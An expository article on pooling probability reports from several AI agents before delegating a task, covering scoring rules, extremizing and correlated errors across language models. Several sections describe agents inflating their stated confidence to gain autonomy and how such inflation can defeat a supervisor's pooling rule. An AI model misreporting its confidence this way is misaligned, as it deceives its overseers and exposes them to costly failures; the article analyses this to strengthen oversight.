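# Combining confidence reports from many AI agents when each gains from being trusted

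## What the supervisor must decide, and how confidence is scored and pooled

Forecast aggregation combines several probabilities for the same event into one. Statisticians have studied it for human experts since at least the 1960s. A new version of the problem arises with AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. A supervisor, who may be a person or another system, asks several agents how likely a plan is to succeed and combines their answers into one probability. If that probability is high enough, the supervisor delegates, which means letting an agent carry out the plan without checking each step.

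Polling AI agents differs from polling human forecasters. Developers train most agents on much the same text, so the agents tend to be wrong about the same questions. Each agent may also gain autonomy by reporting high confidence. The question is how many methods that work for human crowds still work under these conditions.

### The decision

Suppose a company plans to move its customer records to a new database overnight. Its own staff would do the job correctly, at an extra cost of $5,000. If an agent does it alone and fails, the company loses $100,000. When the agent's chance of success is p, delegation has an expected loss of (1 − p) × $100,000, which is less than $5,000 only if p is above 0.95. In general, the threshold is 1 − C/L, where C is the cost of the safe alternative and L is the loss from a failure. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) applies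 the same cost-loss rule to the choice between releasing an AI answer and sending it for human review. The Confidence Game of Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) is a recent formal version of the decision to delegate.

In the example used throughout, five agents each report a 0.90 chance that the migration will succeed. Agents who attempt similar plans succeed 70% of the time (the base rate), and the threshold is 0.95.

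Each 0.90 is a confidence report, the probability that the agent states. The agent's private estimate is the probability it would state if nothing depended on its answer. This definition assumes only that an agent might answer the same question differently when the answer has consequences, not that it holds beliefs in the way a person does. Inflation is reporting more than the private estimate in order to be trusted.

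An agent is tempted to inflate its reported confidence when it has a stake in the supervisor's decision. The stake is whatever the agent gains from the decision itself, apart from any reward for accuracy. The idea comes from Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), in which a mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if the forecast is below some threshold, and rent a banquet hall if it is above. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and knows the threshold, so she knows which forecasts will lead the mayor to rent the hall, whatever she thinks of the weather.

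### Scoring a single agent

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, so about 80% of the plans it rates at 80% succeed. Calibration can be judged only over a long record, not from a single plan. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed only half of the forecasts between 80% and 100%, so the high forecasts were overconfident. The forecasts still carried information, since rain followed just 7% of those below 20%.

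Calibration alone does not make an agent useful. An agent that reports the base rate of 0.70 for every plan is calibrated, but it doesn't help the supervisor tell good plans from bad ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the missing quality sharpness, which is how concentrated the probabilities in each forecast are. They describe the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

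The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For a yes/no question it is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better. For a report of 0.90:

- if the plan succeeds, the score is (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01;
- if the plan fails, the score is (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81.

Brier's original formula also counted the squared error on the opposite outcome, so its scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. In a worked example of ten forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

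Brier wanted a score that would stop forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, from choosing forecasts for their effect on the score. A scoring rule is called proper if the forecaster's expected reward is highest when it reports its private estimate. If an agent's private estimate is 0.70, reporting 0.70 gives an expected Brier score of 0.70 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.90 worsens the expected score to 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.81 = 0.25. For any private estimate q and any report r, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The agent's report affects only the second term, which is zero when r equals q.

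Plausible rules can fail this test. Eric Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers paying a forecaster the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Under that rule, our agent expects 0.58 if it reports honestly (0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30) and 0.70 if it claims certainty, so it gains by claiming certainty. Paying the logarithm of that probability instead makes the rule proper. This logarithmic score is the other proper rule in common use. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred.

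All of this assumes that the forecaster gains only the score from her report. Boutilier's forecaster also gets the banquet hall, and a rule that is proper on its own may not be proper once she adds that gain to her score.

### Pooling several agents

Pooling turns several probabilities into one. The two basic methods average on different scales, one of which is log odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

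| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

The log-odds scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the plan will succeed than if it will fail. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An agent that starts from the base rate of 0.70 and ends at 0.90 has moved from 0.85 to 2.20 on the scale, so its evidence is worth 1.35 units, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Going from 0.90 to the threshold of 0.95 takes another 0.75 units, which is more than half as much evidence for a rise in probability only a quarter as large.

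The simplest way to pool reports is to average the probabilities, which is called linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling instead averages the log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. The two results are usually close, but they can lead to different decisions when the threshold is high. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and two agents report 0.90 and 0.98. The average is 0.94, so the supervisor refuses. The odds are 9 and 49, and their geometric mean is 21, which is a probability of 0.955, so the supervisor delegates. Tammet and colleagues prove that with two reports these pools always fall on the same side of one half. A benchmark that only counts right and wrong answers at that cut-off would therefore score both pools the same, and could not help a supervisor with a threshold of 0.95 choose between them.

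Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds each have advantages. The Brier score of averaged probabilities is never worse than the average of the separate Brier scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this guarantee to justify averaging repeated runs of a forecasting agent, and notes that the proof does not carry over to log odds, where the case for averaging is empirical. Even with the guarantee, the best member of the pool can still score better than the pool itself. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* reports that plain averages often outperform more elaborate methods, which tend to overfit, but that averaging log odds has typically done better still on real forecasts. Current work on language models uses both methods. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) takes linear and log-odds pooling as its main rules and learns from past forecasts how much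 weight to give each model.

The choice of pool makes no difference for the five agents, because averaging identical numbers on any scale returns the same number. Both pools give 0.90, so the supervisor refuses the plan, and it would also refuse if fifty agents reported 0.90. The answer changes in later sections, because 0.90 is the right pooled probability only under particular assumptions about where the reports came from.

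### Three reasons to discount agreement

Five agents reporting 0.90 confidence may not justify more trust than one, because they may have read the same evidence, made the same mistake or shared a motive to sound sure. In each of the cases below, the supervisor sees the same five reports of 0.90.

The right way to combine reports depends first on whether the agents share evidence. At one company, each agent runs its own rehearsal of the migration on a separate sample of the records, and each rehearsal goes well. At another, an engineer has run a single rehearsal and all five agents read the engineer's log, so their five reports describe one test. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each correctly reports a 2/3 chance that the next flip will land heads.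 The right combined answer is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips.

Agents with separate evidence can still misread it in the same way. Suppose each of the five agents again runs its own rehearsal, but each log now contains a warning about shortened customer names. All five dismiss the warning as harmless because they learned from the same online discussions, where such warnings usually were harmless. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) explicitly distinguishes evidence with a common origin from correlated errors in extracting information from evidence, and treats the two as problems that can occur together.

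Models repeat one another's mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Models also share errors when they grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges got the same 51 items wrong out of about a thousand, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

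Agents can share a motive to overstate their confidence without sharing a source or a blind spot. Suppose the five rehearsals are separate, every agent reads its log correctly, and all five agents at each company report 0.90. At one company that is also each agent's private estimate, while at the other each agent privately estimates 0.75 but reports 0.90 because high reports have brought it autonomy before. The agents at the second company could come from five different developers and share no training data, and having the same kind of stake would still be enough to make them all inflate their reports.

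Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Separate tests address shared evidence, and models that fail in different ways address shared mistakes. Only changing how reports are rewarded, or checking them independently, addresses the incentive to seek trust. A supervisor who responds to five agreeing reports by adding models from other developers may therefore miss the problem, if the agreement came from shared evidence or from that incentive.

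### Outcomes that the supervisor never sees

The supervisor can't find out which of these problems a panel has by checking how many of the past plans it put at 0.90 succeeded, because the supervisor refused those plans. Staff moved the records themselves, so nobody knows what the agents would have done.

This is selective observation, or the selective labels problem, a term that Lakkaraju and colleagues coined in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it at a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether software could choose borrowers better than its loan officers did. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but there was no record when the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved. In the general form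 given in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker computes a score for each case, accepts the case if the score reaches a threshold, and observes the outcome only for accepted cases. The supervisor is in the same position, with the pooled probability as the score. Boutilier's mayor, by contrast, can see whether it rained wherever she held the ceremony.

The supervisor sees outcomes only for the plans it delegates, so wrongly delegating a plan is easier to detect than wrongly refusing one. Suppose that plans the panel puts at 0.96 really succeed 70% of the time. The supervisor delegates them, loses $100,000 on each of the three in ten that fail, and soon notices. Now suppose that plans the panel puts at 0.90 really succeed 97% of the time. Delegating one would cost $3,000 in expected losses, against $5,000 for the staff, so each refusal wastes $2,000 on average,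 but the supervisor never sees an outcome that would reveal this. Refused plans can't be given a Brier score either, because the score requires an outcome. Even the 70% base rate is open to doubt. If it comes only from plans that earlier supervisors chose to delegate, it describes plans that looked safe to them, which may not resemble the current one.

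## Extremizing: when the combined forecast should be more confident than its parts

The pooled probability of 0.90 is too low if each of the five agents ran its own rehearsal, because five successful rehearsals are better evidence than one. The usual correction is extremizing, which moves the pooled probability further from the base rate than the average report is.

### Adding up independent evidence

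Each rehearsal is worth 1.350 units of log odds, the distance from the base rate to a report of 0.90. If the rehearsals are independent, the supervisor can start at the base rate and add the five distances. With everything in log odds:

pooled = base rate + (report 1 − base rate) + … + (report 5 − base rate)

pooled = 0.847 + 5 × 1.350 = 7.60

This corresponds to a probability of 0.9995, or about one failure in 2,000 such plans. Delegating would lose about $50 on average, compared with $5,000 for using the staff. Two independent reports of 0.90 would have been enough to justify delegating, because they combine to 0.97.

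Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, point out that every report already includes the base rate. Adding five log odds therefore counts the base rate five times, so the formula subtracts it four times. Averaging the log odds correctly counts the base rate once, but it falls far short because it also divides each agent's own evidence by five.

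### What the formula assumes

The formula has four premises: the reports are honest, the agents are calibrated, the supervisor knows the base rate, and the agents' evidence is independent. In each row of the table below, the supervisor sees the same five reports of 0.90.

| Situation | Correct pooled probability |
| --- | --- |
| All four premises hold | 0.9995 |
| All five agents read the same log | 0.90 |
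| The base rate is really 0.50 | 0.99998 |
| The base rate is really 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Only 80% of plans rated at 0.90 succeed | 0.97 |
| Each agent's private estimate is 0.75 | 0.89 |

The base rate matters because it determines whether a report is evidence for or against an event. If 95% of similar plans succeed, a report of 0.90 is evidence against success, and five independent reports of 0.90 bring the probability down to 0.31. Many extremizing methods ignore the base rate and push the average away from 0.5. Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. Suppose two forecasters with independent evidence each put the chance of rain at 30%. Both have found evidence of rain, so the formula raises the probability to 62%. Doubling the average log odds, which pushes the forecast away from 0.5, lowers it to 16%.

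Independence here means that among plans that will succeed, one agent's evidence doesn't help predict another's, and that the same holds among plans that will fail. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the danger of wrongly assuming independence with tests for a disease that affects one person in a thousand, where a positive result is ten times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't. When five tests come back positive, the probability that the patient has the disease is 99% if the tests' errors are independent, but only 1% if the tests always err together.

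The supervisor can decide without assuming that the agents are fully independent. Reaching the 0.95 threshold takes 2.10 units of log odds beyond the base rate, about as much as one and a half independent reports would supply. The supervisor therefore has to judge whether the five agents' reports together provide more evidence than that.

Poor calibration does less damage in this example but still matters. If only 80% of the plans an agent rates at 0.90 succeed, each report is worth 0.54 units instead of 1.35. The pooled probability of 0.97 is still above the threshold, but failure is more than 50 times as likely as the formula implied.

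### What human forecasting tournaments found

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for extremizing, based on research on human crowds. The first is a side effect of averaging probabilities, which can't go above 1 or below 0. Suppose the evidence supports 0.95, and two forecasters misjudge it by 1.5 units of log odds in opposite directions. Their errors cancel on the log-odds scale, but the probabilities they report, 0.99 and 0.81, average to 0.90. Taking the median avoids this, and averaging log odds arguably does too.

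The other reason is that each forecaster allows for what they don't know. A careful forecaster with only part of the evidence stays close to the base rate, even though the group may have most of the evidence between them. This affects the average, the median and the average log odds. Only this reason could apply to the five agents, because their reports are identical and so have no scatter for averaging to distort.

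The simplest way to extremize is to multiply the average log odds by a single number. A factor of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and a factor of 1.34 raises the five agents' combined forecast from 0.90 to 0.95. Satopää and colleagues proposed this one-parameter model in 2014 and applied it to geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of forecasters for a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Extremizing generally improved the project's average forecasts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, warns that the factor gives the analyst one more number to choose. A factor that suited past questions will suit new ones only if the new forecasters share about as much evidence as the old ones.

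Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, derive the factor from the amount of overlap. In their partial information framework, many small pieces of information, some favorable and some unfavorable, jointly decide whether the event happens. Each forecaster sees only some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given those. If N forecasters each see a share δ of all the information, and any two have a fraction λ of theirs in common, the factor is

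γ × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The factor multiplies the average on the probit scale, which resembles log odds but uses the normal distribution. With complete overlap, γ and the factor are both 1, so the plain average is right.

Suppose five forecasters each see 30% of the information and all report 0.90. This version of the model assumes a base rate of 0.50, so the results aren't directly comparable with the migration example. The best pooled probability is 0.994 if they share half of what they see, 0.955 if they share three quarters, and 0.92 if they share nine tenths. With a threshold of 0.95, the decision changes at an overlap of roughly three quarters.

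The framework explains why the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, the top 1% of the tournament's participants each year, often needed little or no extremizing. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to how much each member knew and how much of that knowledge the members shared. Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly also seemed to need less extremizing. A supervisor may therefore not need to extremize the average forecast of well-informed agents that have all read the same material, however good the agents are.

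They also tested the model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a given date. Averaging probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132, averaging log odds gave 0.128, and the partial information model gave 0.123, a small gain on a small set of events. For each event, the model estimated how much the forecasters' information overlapped using only their reports. It relied partly on how similar the reports were, because people who share most of their information tend to give similar forecasts. By this method, five identical reports of 0.90 look like complete overlap, so the supervisor should leave the average at 0.90.

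### When shared evidence calls for less confidence

Satopää and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to help than to hurt unless all the forecasters have the same information. In some cases, though, the right correction is to move the pooled probability closer to the base rate than the average report is, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call anti-extremizing.

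One of their examples is easy to adapt to software agents. Suppose a tool's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so before any tests, the next run has a 0.50 probability of success. Two agents each see the results of two test runs, one of which is the same for both. The first sees two successes and reports 0.75. The second sees one success and one failure and reports 0.50. The average is 0.625.

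Because the first agent saw only successes, the supervisor can infer that the shared run succeeded and the second agent's private run failed. Two of the three runs therefore succeeded, and the correct probability for the next run is 0.60. The average was too high because it counted the shared success twice. If the agents had made the same reports after seeing four separate runs, three of the four would have succeeded, and the correct probability would have been 0.67. The supervisor should therefore anti-extremize this pair of reports when the agents share a run and extremize it when all the runs are separate.

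The answer in this example depends on the agents' disagreement. If both had reported 0.75, the correct answer would have been 0.80 even with a shared run. Shared evidence is therefore a weak reason to go below 0.90 when all five agents report 0.90. A stronger reason would be that the agents are overconfident or have inflated their reports.

Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their approach on machine forecasters that had learned from the same data, a case closer to the supervisor's problem than the tournament is. They trained three standard algorithms on about a million home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and on about 73,000 used-car purchases, of which 12.3% were bad buys. A pooling rule that included the base rate and allowed for correlation predicted the outcomes more accurately than existing methods. However, the researchers fitted the rule to known outcomes, which a supervisor who has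 refused most plans lacks.

### Choosing a factor without knowing the overlap

A supervisor who can't measure the overlap might look for a rule that works reasonably well whatever the overlap is. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that a weighted average of forecasts doesn't behave like a forecast based on all the forecasters' information, and propose a linear correction that moves the average away from the overall mean. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, prove a guarantee for a rule of this kind, which averages the forecasts and multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by a constant.

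Their benchmark is someone who has all the experts' information and knows how it fits together. They measure how much this ideal forecaster improves on the base rate, in squared error, and what share of that improvement a pooling rule is sure to achieve. For five experts:

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the possible improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Trust one expert at random | 0.200 |
| Average the forecasts | 0.336 |
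| Average, then extremize from the base rate | 0.412 |

No rule that does not use the base rate can guarantee more than 0.360, so knowing the base rate helps more than any refinement of the average.

The guarantees require what Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. Roughly, each additional expert's information must add less value the more information the supervisor already has. Suppose instead that the migration works only if the old and new databases use the same text encoding, and that one agent has checked the old database and another the new one. If each database is equally likely to use either of two encodings, both agents report 0.50. They could settle the question by combining their findings, but no rule for pooling the two reports can recover the answer.

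Even with that condition, a fixed factor is a compromise. Suppose the supervisor knows only that five experts are either fully independent or exact copies. In a simple model with normally distributed evidence, the right factor is 5 if they are independent and 1 if they are copies. The best compromise is 5/3, which achieves 56% of the possible improvement in either case. That factor is too small for independent experts and too large for copies, and the supervisor could not learn which error it was making from more reports of the same kind.

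The factor that gives the guarantee in the table depends on the number of experts and approaches √3 (about 1.73) for large panels. In the migration example, any factor above 1.25 takes the pooled probability past the threshold, and a factor of 1.73 would give 1.05, which isn't a valid probability. The theorem covers any numerical forecast and concerns average squared error, so it doesn't establish that a particular plan is safe to delegate.

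### Do AI forecasters need extremizing?

The tournament results came from people who had read different things, whereas AI models have much more in common, so the best factor for them could be quite different. This can be tested with data from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events that have not happened yet. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* uses its records to test whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. It compares 70 model forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member answered. Within each group, it sets aside the strongest model and pairs the weaker ones, which gives 1,121 pairs. It uses half of the questions to set each model's weight and the other half to test the results.

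| Pooling rule | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model |
| --- | --- |
| Linear pool with learned weights | 28.1% |
| Log-odds pool with learned weights | 7.5% |
| Simple average of probabilities | 6.2% |
| Simple average of log odds | 4.6% |
| Log-odds pool with both weights fixed at 0.56 | 3.9% |

The fixed weights in the last row add up to 1.12, so that rule extremizes slightly. It did a little worse than the simple average of log odds, which is mild evidence against extremizing by default.

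The large gap between the two learned rules is weaker evidence about extremizing than it seems, because only the linear pool could scale every forecast down. Its weights didn't have to add up to 1, and in nine of the 16 groups the best pair's weights added up to about 0.8 or less. One pair's weights total 0.68, which turns two reports of 0.90 into 0.61. This helps if the models' forecasts lean too far toward "yes". The log-odds pool had no constant term, so it could only stretch or shrink forecasts around 0.5.

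When two forecasters' log-odds are combined, weights that total 1 average them. If the forecasters had independent evidence and the base rate were 0.50, the weights should total 2. Among the best pairs from each of the 16 groups, the learned weights totaled between 0.76 and 1.58, with a median of 1.01. The typical pair therefore needed essentially no extremizing, and even the highest total was well below 2.

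The totals also varied by subject. On politics, 10 of the 12 best pairs had totals above 1, the highest being 1.21. On finance, seven of nine had totals below 1, and one was 0.29. The strongest single models scored between 0.21 and 0.25 on the finance questions, where always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. When forecasts contain so little information, moving them back toward 0.5 barely worsens their scores. A supervisor shouldn't expect one factor to work for both database migrations and legal questions.

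Overconfident models or a base rate far from 0.5 would also produce low totals, so these weights don't isolate the effect of shared evidence. The totals come from pairs that the study selected for doing best on the test questions. Still, the results for larger panels suggest that the models share evidence. With the learned linear pool, some pair matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups. The count was 12 with three models and 11 with four or five. Under the independence formula, by contrast, a fifth model that reports 0.90 adds as much evidence as the first.

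### Extremizing also multiplies inflation

No one in these studies gave a forecaster more autonomy for reporting a high number, but the supervisor's agents have a stake in the decision, which changes the case for extremizing. Suppose the five agents have independent evidence and private estimates of 0.75, but each reports 0.90. The correct pooled probability is 0.89, so the supervisor should refuse to delegate. Using the inflated reports, the formula gives 0.9995, and the supervisor delegates. It expects to lose about $50, but the true expected loss is nearly $11,000.

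Each agent has inflated its report by 1.10 units of log odds. Averaging the log odds leaves the combined forecast inflated by 1.10 units, while the formula adds up all five contributions and leaves it inflated by 5.49. The errors don't partly cancel in that sum, as independent mistakes would, because every agent gains by erring in the same direction.

Much smaller exaggerations would be enough. Suppose the agents have no evidence about the plan, so their private estimates equal the base rate of 0.70. If each reports 0.78, the formula gives 0.95, which meets the threshold. Such an exaggeration is hard to detect. If plans that an agent rates at 0.78 succeed 70% of the time, the supervisor would need to see the outcomes of about 130 of them before the gap reached two standard errors.

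Inflated reports also raise an average, but an average cannot exceed the highest report. For the pooled probability to reach 0.95, at least one agent must claim 0.95 or more, and the supervisor can compare that agent's past claims of 0.95 with what happened. With extremizing, the pooled probability can reach 0.95 even when every agent reports less.

Fitting the factor to past outcomes gives some protection against inflated reports, because habitual inflation makes high reports less reliable and so lowers the best factor. This works only if the agents inflated as much in the past as they do now. A factor fitted to a forecasting benchmark, where agents don't gain autonomy by reporting high confidence, will be too large once the same models can gain from the supervisor's decision.

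## Correlated errors: how many separate opinions a panel of AI models holds

Five reports of 0.90 justify a pooled probability of 0.9995 if the agents are independent, but only 0.90 if they amount to a single opinion. AI models trained on much the same text fall somewhere in between, so the supervisor needs to know how independent they are.

### The effective number of votes

Errors are correlated when models fail on the same questions more often than they would by chance. To measure this, researchers give two models the same questions, record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, and calculate the correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions.

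The effective number of votes is how many independent votes would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones. For k models whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of r, the standard formula, which comes from survey sampling, is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each model counts as a full vote when r = 0, and the whole panel counts as one vote when r = 1. For values in between, the total approaches 1/r as the panel grows, so at r = 0.25 even a thousand models count as fewer than four votes.

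The formula describes how much noise remains in an average. Suppose each agent's reading of a plan's quality has random noise of variance 1. The average of k independent readings has noise of variance 1/k. If the noise in any two readings has correlation r, the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number of votes is the smaller number of independent readings that would give the same variance.

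The same number applies to evidence in log odds if the evidence is Gaussian and equally correlated. Suppose an agent's reading is centered on +m for plans that will succeed and on −m for plans that will fail, with normally distributed noise. By Bayes' rule, a single reading x is worth 2mx units of log odds. All k readings together are worth the sum of those amounts divided by 1 + (k − 1)r. The supervisor can therefore add up the agents' evidence as if it were independent and then divide by that number. In log odds, this gives:

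pooled = base rate + effective votes × (average report − base rate)

The effective number of votes is thus an extremizing factor, measured from the base rate.

### Discounting the five reports

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation of 0.391 among its judges. If the five agents are equally correlated, they count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.391) = 1.95 votes. The pooled log odds are then 0.847 + 1.95 × 1.350 = 3.48, a probability of about 0.97. The expected loss from delegating rises from $50 to about $3,000. That is still less than the $5,000 cost of using the staff, so the supervisor delegates, but by a much smaller margin.

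| Correlation r | Votes from five agents | Pooled probability, five agents | Limit for a very large panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 2.78 | 0.990 | 0.9995 |
| 0.391 | 1.95 | 0.970 | 0.987 |
| 0.59 | 1.49 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With five agents, the decision changes when r passes about 0.55. Above about 0.64, no number of agents reporting 0.90 can justify delegating.

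However, 0.391 is only a stand-in, because it is the correlation between right-or-wrong answers, and the formula uses the correlation between pieces of evidence. Recording only whether each answer was right hides part of that correlation, because it leaves out how far each reading fell from the line between right and wrong. The judges were wrong about a third of the time. In the Gaussian model, errors that common with a correlation of 0.391 imply a correlation of about 0.59 between pieces of evidence. Five agents with that correlation count as 1.49 votes, which gives a pooled probability of 0.946, so the supervisor refuses.

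In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. Among 67 models answering mathematics problems, the right-or-wrong answers had an average correlation of 0.53, but the underlying correlation was 0.78. Real evidence about a database migration also may not be Gaussian, and agents may be more or less alike on migrations than on benchmark questions. The supervisor should therefore treat 0.97 as an illustration of how large the discount can be, and measure the correlation on its own tasks if it can.

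### How alike the models are

A May 2026 paper tested nine AI judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, from seven model families. Each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The paper treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and panels of five were already equivalent to 1.96 on average. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their judgments more alike and reduced the total for all nine to 1.94.

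All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Equally accurate but independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the 90.9% figure could be higher for clearer questions. Still, a supervisor with a threshold of 0.95 could not have relied on these nine models even when they all agreed.

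Across three sets of questions, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* puts human panels at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI judges. The human panels were simulated by drawing ten labels for each item from the pool of human answers. The comparison also favors people, because the right answer was whatever most annotators said. A mistake that most people make would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

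*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. In public records of 349 models on one leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. For 71 models on another leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with a third by chance. The paper also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and those errors were correlated too.

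More accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern among 130 models from a public leaderboard. Accurate models often agree because they are often right, so the researchers used a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy and treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity still rose with capability. If that trend has continued, a supervisor who upgrades all five agents will get fewer mistakes, but the agents will share a larger proportion of them.

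Different models can also make the same mistakes consistently. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026), Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) on 46 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. Chance would have produced 27% to 38%, given which letters each model favored when wrong. Both companies' models usually repeated these wrong answers when asked again, so asking each agent several times would not have exposed them. However, each pair of models was wrong together on only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

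Choosing agents from different companies does not eliminate correlated errors. Among the nine judges, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models in 2026 and found that Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that similarity is because the comparison included correct answers and both models were usually right.

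These studies all concern answers to questions, but the supervisor receives probabilities. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro contrasts this with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research reported for human forecasters.

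The figure of 0.77 should not go into the formula for effective votes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and since all three models face the same outcome, their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. For example, if half of all events happen and two forecasters ignore the questions and each pick random numbers between 0 and 1, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75.

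In the same data, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Pooling cannot remove an error that every member makes in the same direction, so the average of the three forecasts was also too high, by about 11 points.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The effective number of votes compares a panel's members two at a time, so it doesn't measure how often three or more agents all fail together. Suppose two panels, each with three agents, judge whether 100 plans will succeed. In both panels, each agent is wrong about 20 plans, and any two agents are both wrong about 10.

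| Number of plans | Panel whose errors come in pairs | Panel with a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three right | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two wrong | 30 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 10 |

Every pair of models in both panels has an error correlation of 0.375, so each panel is worth 1.71 independent votes. Each panel is also unanimous on 70 plans. The panel whose errors come in pairs is always right when it is unanimous, while the panel with a shared blind spot is wrong in one of every seven unanimous verdicts. A supervisor who acts only on unanimous verdicts could trust the first panel completely and should be wary of the second, but could not use their accuracy and pairwise correlations to tell which is which.

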